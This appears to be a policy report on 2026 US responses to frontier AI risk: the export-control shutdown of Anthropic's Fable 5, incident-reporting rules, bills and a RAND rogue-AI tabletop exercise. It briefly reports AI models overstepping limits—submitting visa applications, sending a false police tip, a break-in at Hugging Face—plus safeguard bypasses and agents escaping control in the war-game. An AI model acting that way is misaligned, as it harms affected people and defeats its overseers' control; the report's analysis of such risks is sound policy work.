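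Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, and more plausible than the one behind the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion Legaltech sued, which left little for a judge to block.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify in real time which of its users were foreign.

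An internet address shows roughly where someone is, and a bank card usually shows where the bank is, but neither shows citizenship. A French student in Ohio looks the same as her American roommate, while an American on holiday in Lisbon looks foreign. To comply more narrowly, Anthropic would have had to collect and check passports or residence permits from people who had signed up with little more than an email address, and keep out anyone who borrowed a friend's account. By Anthropic's count, the order affected a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

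Business customers would have been harder still. Many companies build the model into their own products through an automated connection called an API, so Anthropic sees the customer's account but not necessarily the person typing. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that each customer would have had to find every tool, agent and automatic fallback that could send a request to either model, and then work out which employees and contractors could trigger such a request, even indirectly. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company might not have known that it was using Fable 5.

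Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell access to Anthropic's models, would have needed similar checks. Anthropic would also have had to separate its own staff by immigration status.

All this would probably have taken months. A differently worded order could have taken effect the same night with far less disruption. When Commerce eased the restriction on 26 June, it listed approved organisations and let all their employees use Mythos 5, whatever their nationality. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. This made each organisation responsible for its own people, and nobody had to check passports. Reddie (2026) quotes the wording in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

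An approved list would have suited Mythos 5 from the start, because only vetted partners had it. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so a list would still have cut off nearly all its users. If Commerce was mainly worried about the countries named in its regulation, it could have ordered Anthropic to block connections from them. Determined users can disguise their location, but this would have inconvenienced far fewer people.

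Reddie notes in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic, and the shutdown made the order more visible. But the company had an hour and a half to respond on a Friday evening and faced criminal penalties for mistakes, so it is hard to say what else it could safely have done.

### Was the danger real?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest early version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a highly credible partner of both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail and give users a working cyber weapon. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Sacks's telling, Anthropic refused, putting a consumer product ahead of safety, and the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort.

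The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos's abilities this way. The claim comes from anonymous sources.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night. The company said that officials had given it only spoken evidence and that the letter did not explain the security concern. It said it had seen a demonstration of a few minor flaws, all already known. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that if the government required perfect safeguards, it would have to halt nearly every new frontier model.

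Anthropic's own later tests mostly supported its position. The company reported on 30 June that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Its first statement had not mentioned that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model the company tested could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If a Chinese model could do the same work, switching off Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from Chinese hackers.

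Officials did not have those results on 12 June. In the first hours, nobody can be sure whether a newly discovered weakness in a model's safeguards is narrow or the first sign of something much worse. If the worse case had been true, every extra day online would have given attackers more time to exploit the weakness. A short pause is a reasonable precaution under those conditions, because two weeks without one AI model does much less harm than an attack on a power grid.

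That defence would be more convincing if the government had treated similar models alike. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which encouraged the suspicion that the administration was punishing an enemy. But about two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model too, so at least some officials had a wider concern.

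Commerce lifted the order and let Fable 5 return after Anthropic had blocked one technique, which also suggests that the original danger was modest. That would have been an odd decision if officials still thought the model could easily become a cyber weapon. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Outside opinion on the first night was mostly hostile to the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump. Ball could not understand why an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China would stop Britons from using the best American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would drive Chinese-born researchers home. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic,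 saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

In a letter of 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who in the administration could restore access, and on what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

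Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of this at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the alarm. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not given the order the formal review that a licence application would get, and said the law did not require one.

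An "is informed" letter is fast partly because it skips that review. But during the review, another department might have pointed out that the order would lock out defenders, or that other models could do the same thing.

### What it took to lift the order

The first concession came after two weeks, on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline for five more days. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who the approved users were.

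On 30 June Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach unauthorized users.

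Anthropic had also trained a new filter with the government's help. It says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, computing power for government research, and staff to work alongside government testers.

It also proposed a common scale for judging such bypasses, which might have prevented much of the argument. Developers would score each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure. Officials might have scored it higher, but both sides would have been using the same criteria.

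The government had its own reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic had just filed for a share listing, and Bove points out that investors now had to consider the risk that officials might switch off its best product at will.

### Other powers

The President could also try using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Act suits a hosted model better than export law does in one respect, because the Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has exempted "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this route is even shakier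 than the one Commerce took.

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, gives the President more direct power over companies. He can require them to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government might use it to claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the result would be close to nationalisation. She adds that this use is legally contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

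President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress, but by then the government had held the mills for nearly eight weeks. A seizure can therefore have an effect even if the government later loses in court.

Officials could seize an AI company's data centres in a day, but the company would be harder to run than a seized steel mill because they would depend on a few hundred specialists, many of them foreign nationals, who could resign. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project would need clear rules for an emergency pause, a board of technical experts with legal authority, and plans for events such as the theft of the weights. She also proposes an urgent channel for warnings, modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up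 in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The government could build such a channel for AI without nationalising anything.

The Pentagon has used a narrower power against Anthropic. In March it declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that governments normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The military had to stop using Anthropic's models, and defence contractors could not use them in government work. Because this is a power over purchasing, everyone else could still use the models. The NSA also used Mythos Preview despite the label.

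The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation did not rest on a credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the contract talks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, so a designation that had taken effect in a day had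 been in force for eight months.

None of these laws was written to give a government the power to switch off an AI model. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two House members introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, to create such a power.

### Asking instead of ordering

Officials often don't need to order a developer to limit a release, because they can ask. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI said publicly that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

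A request has advantages in the first days. Officials can make it before a model is released and people come to depend on it, and they can change the terms by phone if new test results come in. They don't have to stretch an export law to cover a chatbot, and they can give defenders access while withholding the model from the public. But outsiders may never learn of the request. Customers who lose access have no order to challenge, and a company that isn't on the approved list may not know whom to ask.

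Refusing has also become riskier for developers since June. That month's presidential order left it voluntary for them to share models with the government before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera doubted that the government could compel the next frontier developer to do so. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not.

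## What rules follow the first alarm?

The alarms of 2026 led to a lot of new American policy, but by early December almost all of it was voluntary. The main laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both passed before either Claude Mythos Preview or the summer's break-ins.

### The warning-shot argument

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe hope that a "warning shot" will come first, meaning an event frightening enough to change policy but mild enough for society to survive. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes tend to happen in brief "windows", when a problem has the public's attention, somebody has a workable proposal, and politicians want to act. A frightening event can create the attention and perhaps the political will, but somebody must already have written the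 proposal.

For example, in 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people in the United States. No law had required its maker to test it. The Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because it was mislabelled, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. In June 1938, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. It could act that fast partly because a bill to replace the old drug law had been before it since 1933.

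Sceptics reply that governments without a plan waste such moments or misuse them. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around", but those ideas may be bad. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It contained surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years, and many members of Congress voted for it without reading the final text. An alarm that does little damage can also reassure people. If an AI agent breaks into a company and nobody gets hurt, some will conclude that the existing precautions are about right.

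### From the March framework to the June order

The United States is a fairly hard test of the warning-shot argument because its government began the year opposed to regulating AI. None of the federal measures below has a stated penalty for developers.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it asks of developers | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | National Policy Framework for AI | Nothing, as it only advises Congress | Nobody |
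| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access for government testers before release | NSA, CISA, Treasury and others |
| July | Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | Voluntary reports of flaws | Treasury and CISA |
| August | Unpublished testing framework | Details of the access offered under the June order | White House |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | The companies themselves |
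| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Nothing by itself | Four senior officials |
| 9 October | Demand for incident reports | Immediate disclosure and repair of harm | Super Intelligence Force |
| 16 October | Guidance on incidents in training and testing | Ten voluntary practices | Nobody |

The March framework recommended against new regulation. Its advice on national security, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes, was to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a few weeks later, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after that.

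Under the order, the NSA and other agencies devise a classified set of tests that measures how well a model can attack computer systems. A model that does well enough counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* notes that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

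An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was shorter. The Brennan Center also objects that nobody has the final say. If government testers are still worried when the 30 days run out, the developer can apparently go ahead.

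A month is enough time to learn that a model is dangerous, but probably not enough to do much about it, because most of the open-source flaws remained unfixed even after Project Glasswing's much longer head start.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the tests, but on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models offline. This fits the sceptics' prediction fairly well, because officials who suddenly wanted to stop a model had no suitable power and used the closest one they had, much as the drug regulators had relied on the word "elixir". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described an administration making policy in real time, after a month of reversals. Commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that Congress should fix the problem as soon as possible, partly because the company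 had no due process.

### The unpublished framework and Gold Eagle

The White House said agencies had finished the testing framework on schedule, but did not disclose its contents or who had reviewed it. Companies had seen a draft and sent back edits. Officials then presented the final version at a meeting in early August and did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were relying largely on memory, Axios reported. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers they would know when they were making one. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

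Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and a hostile state could learn what worries the NSA. They seem to have less reason to keep secret the rule about which models count. The framework also contained no process for reporting incidents to the public, although the Hugging Face break-in had been public since 16 July.

The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which became Gold Eagle. In July the administration described a broad system for coordinating repairs, but Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that CISA narrowed the project on 14 August. Gold Eagle would now sort incoming reports, remove duplicates and pass the rest to VINCE, an existing platform.

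Removing duplicates helps when several companies' models find the same bug. But the main delays in Anthropic's programme came from checking reports and waiting for volunteers to write patches, and Gold Eagle adds no volunteers. Critics also fear that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract thieves.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which resell frontier models, are not signatories. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

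Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company promised. The first is internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking and unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from both. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but its text suggests only that Congress might turn the promises into law "over time". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

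The short history of promises like these isn't encouraging. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023 and followed them with an executive order that October. Trump rescinded the order on the day he took office in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. His own order of June 2026 repeats some of the tasks in Biden's.

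The Accord did gain some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could in principle sue a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, but only if the promise is specific enough to establish that the company broke it.

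The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from its first formal meeting on 15 October, which would put the deadline at 12 February 2027. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

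Clayton thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority he would have, or whether he would set safety standards or review models, MeriTalk reported.

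On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memorandum, which is mostly about misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It is much less clear what the department would do about a model that breaks into a company without being told to.

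### The October demand for incident reports

On 9 October the Force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which cites no statute and specifies no penalty.

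Reports differ on what prompted it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, points to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications through the State Department's website. Curi and colleagues describe a broader disclosure by Anthropic and separately mention a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. The Force's own statement refers to "various prior incidents" involving government and other systems, which Anthropic had reported that day, but names neither case. The disclosure as a whole therefore seems to have been the trigger, though the visa applications involved the federal government most directly. The State Department said that nothing had compromised its systems, so "breaches" is too strong a word for those applications.

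Eight days later, Clayton cited the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). This suggests that the demand of 9 October had not already created a legal duty. Clayton still put pressure on Anthropic, and in the same interview he rejected the idea that a developer could escape blame because its system had acted autonomously. Michael is now responsible for designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

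### What counts as an incident?

A company can't report incidents consistently until it knows what counts as one. On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) offered a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. A "control incident" happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed, even if no outsider is affected. The definition excludes actions an agent takes because an attacker tricked it with hidden instructions, since the agencies treat those actions as instructed.

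An ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, even if it hacks nothing. If an agent running on Heron, the imaginary hacking model, transferred company money without permission, that would be a control incident even if it had used a valid password. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

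In their voluntary incident practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask companies to meet any existing legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA and to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. They also ask companies to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

This guidance is the best American evidence for preparing plans in advance. It came out a day after the Force's first meeting, but the work had started much earlier, so officials had some guidance on rogue agents nearly ready when they suddenly wanted it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the work to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026. The workshop slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quote the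 plan's warning that prudent planning is necessary in case AI systems fail.

The guidance does much less for the people an agent harms. One of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but the practices are voluntary, so a victim has no right under them to hear from the developer. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed, which is a little unfair given the practice on coordination.

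Companies also have a reason to say little. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would help someone suing the company. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976. Pilots report close calls to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents, so an AI version would presumably work better for near-misses than for a break-in.

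Reporting deadlines would not help with incidents that nobody has noticed. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered it in late September and contacted the police in early October. A strict deadline for reporting after discovery might have shortened the delay of more than two months by a few days.

### Bills before Congress

Congress could turn some of this into law. Members introduced several bills after the alarms, but none had passed by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

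The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their models and suspend risky accounts. According to Faegre Drinker, a company that used one of these capabilities would have to report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The bill would give officials the direct power they lacked in June, but it would do little about open-weight models. The reporting duty also seems to apply only when a company uses one of the capabilities, which might make companies hesitate to use them.

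Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary access under the June order with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties. This would close the most obvious gap in the order, because reckless developers are the least likely to volunteer. But it would also give an agency that breaks into foreign computers an early look at every new hacking model, which other countries would notice. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate attacks by AI systems and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

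The FRONTIER Act has the clearest link to an alarm. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner for an AI bill that would override state laws. LawAI reports that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who eventually joined him, wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her. They published a discussion draft in early June and introduced the part about frontier models on 23 July, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

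The bill would have the government license independent organisations to judge whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves the technical standards out of the statute, so they can change. The bill would also require incident reports. But the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the sponsors want a uniform national standard to replace differing state rules, so the bill could displace California's existing reporting law.

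### Calls to slow down

Some of the strongest demands for rules came from inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Clayton rejected a pause on 30 September, arguing that other countries would carry on without the United States.

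Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that can afford auditors and resident evaluators may welcome rules that a new competitor can't afford. A compulsory wait could also help today's leaders stay ahead. But the wait would most hurt whichever company has the strongest unreleased models, and METR had just found Anthropic using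 such models to speed up its own research. Congress could answer much of Sacks's objection by exempting smaller developers from the more expensive duties. The FRONTIER Act already varies its requirements by size.

The companies would have trouble slowing down together without a law. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing the companies of coordinating the pace of development, and Crowell & Moring warns that the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise similar concerns.

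### The duties that already bind

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. It is less clear how far the Act covers a research model that its developer never puts on the market, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

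Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

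The definition is narrow. It covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That helps explain why Axios found that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face, and it is unclear whether they would have covered the visa forms.

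SB 53 does more to limit secrecy. Large developers must regularly send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unannounced ones. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from punishment by their employer for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. The protection doesn't obviously cover sharing information with outside researchers, the reported reason OpenAI fired three of its safety staff.

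## How do officials decide in rehearsed AI crises?

Officials who role-play an AI crisis spend much of their time asking who caused it and whether they can believe what a developer tells them. The answers matter because officials would respond to a Chinese attack and to a rogue AI in nearly opposite ways. Governments faced some of the same difficulties during the alarms of 2026, especially their dependence on developers for information. But no government is publicly known to have had to decide yet whether to blame another state for something a runaway AI did.

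### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of war games, runs a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants discuss a prepared crisis and choose how to respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, held over two months starting in spring 2025.

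The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a security crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and led the discussion. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. RAND set the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that politics and technology had otherwise barely changed.

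The four groups had 50 members. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior enough for RAND to class as principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. One group had only officials, while another had 11 analysts and one official.

In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems in the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players have to tell the President how to respond and prevent another attack.

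In the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

### Why everything waited on attribution

All four groups argued in the first turn about who had carried out the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

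| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

The players thought that the United States could not do all of this at once. If the President mobilises against China and then learns that an AI was responsible, he will need China's help to stop the agents, because they are running on Chinese networks as well as American ones. But the Chinese government will have just watched the United States prepare for war, and may well think the new explanation is a trick. If he instead cooperates with China and China turns out to be the attacker, American officials will have told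 their enemy how much they know, and Chinese forces will have had extra days to move on Taiwan.

How sure he should be before mobilising depends on how much damage each possible mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly mobilising would do three times as much damage as wrongly cooperating. Mobilising is then the better choice only if the probability that China did it is above 75%, because at exactly 75%, a one-in-four chance of the larger mistake is as bad as a three-in-four chance of the smaller one. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. These figures are invented, but they show how two advisers could agree from the same intelligence that China was probably responsible and still recommend opposite responses.

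Waiting for better evidence also lets the agents keep spreading. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. That is worrying because officials are likely to be most uncertain about further attacks in the first days, when they also know least about who carried out the last one.

A similar incident occurred without AI in February 1998, when intruders broke into Pentagon computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators soon traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

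Knowing which AI model an attacker used may not identify the attacker. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations. A hacker from China allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. An investigator who knew only the models involved might have blamed the Chinese state, an American company or neither.

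The choice may be a little less stark than the players thought. A call to Beijing commits the United States to very little, and officials could ask China about damage to Chinese networks while quietly keeping American forces on alert. A visible mobilisation would be much harder to reverse.

The players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would be useful whoever was responsible:

- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, including command and communications;
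- isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised;
- plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

The second step is riskier than the label "no-regret" suggests. Hospitals and banks depend on data centres, so cutting one off could hurt people even if the attacker had never touched it. The players knew their emergency measures would have side effects and asked for estimates, but nobody could supply them.

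### What the players found missing

Many players thought existing capabilities would not be enough. They said an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn, so they put most of their hopes in preparation.

They wanted a team that could capture a copy of the AI, study it quickly, and determine where it came from and whether the attack was deliberate. Most people with the right skills work for AI companies, so the government would probably have to borrow them. That would be awkward if one of those companies had built the AI.

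All four groups also wanted to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They did not know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would need help from the manufacturers, many of them foreign. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because an attacker might already control the software. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

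They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for communications that the AI could not have compromised. They wanted ways to attack the agents, from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Another request was for a back channel to China, set up before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the problem.

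Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to act like civil-defence volunteers and destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In every group, some players wanted a plan to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the crisis, which would be hard to do while isolating data centres.

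A few organisations have published parts of such plans. The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, grades incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. It classes an incident as a "deviation" if it causes less economic damage than the US Department of Homeland Security's threshold for a national-level event. The 2026 break-ins would presumably count as deviations, and the second turn of Robot Insurgency as at least a "bounded" loss of control.

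The scale would have been less useful in the first turn. Officials cannot tell how hard an AI system is to stop until they have tried, and 26 deaths with scattered disruption might not look like the start of a worldwide loss of control. But a government could use the grades to agree in advance which powers apply at each level of emergency. Stix and colleagues call for emergency response plans that are easy to enact, though most of their practical advice is about preventing emergencies by keeping AI systems out of high-stakes settings where possible and giving them only the tools and permissions they need.

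The American guidance of October 2026 on incidents in training and testing covers some of what the players wanted, including definitions and contacts between companies and agencies. But it is written for companies and does not cover which infrastructure the President's advisers should disconnect.

### How much can four games show?

An exercise like this is a good way to find questions that nobody in the room can answer. If four groups with different mixes of people all ask how to switch off one class of robot, and nobody knows, the government probably lacks a plan. That finding is useful even if the players are not typical of real officials.

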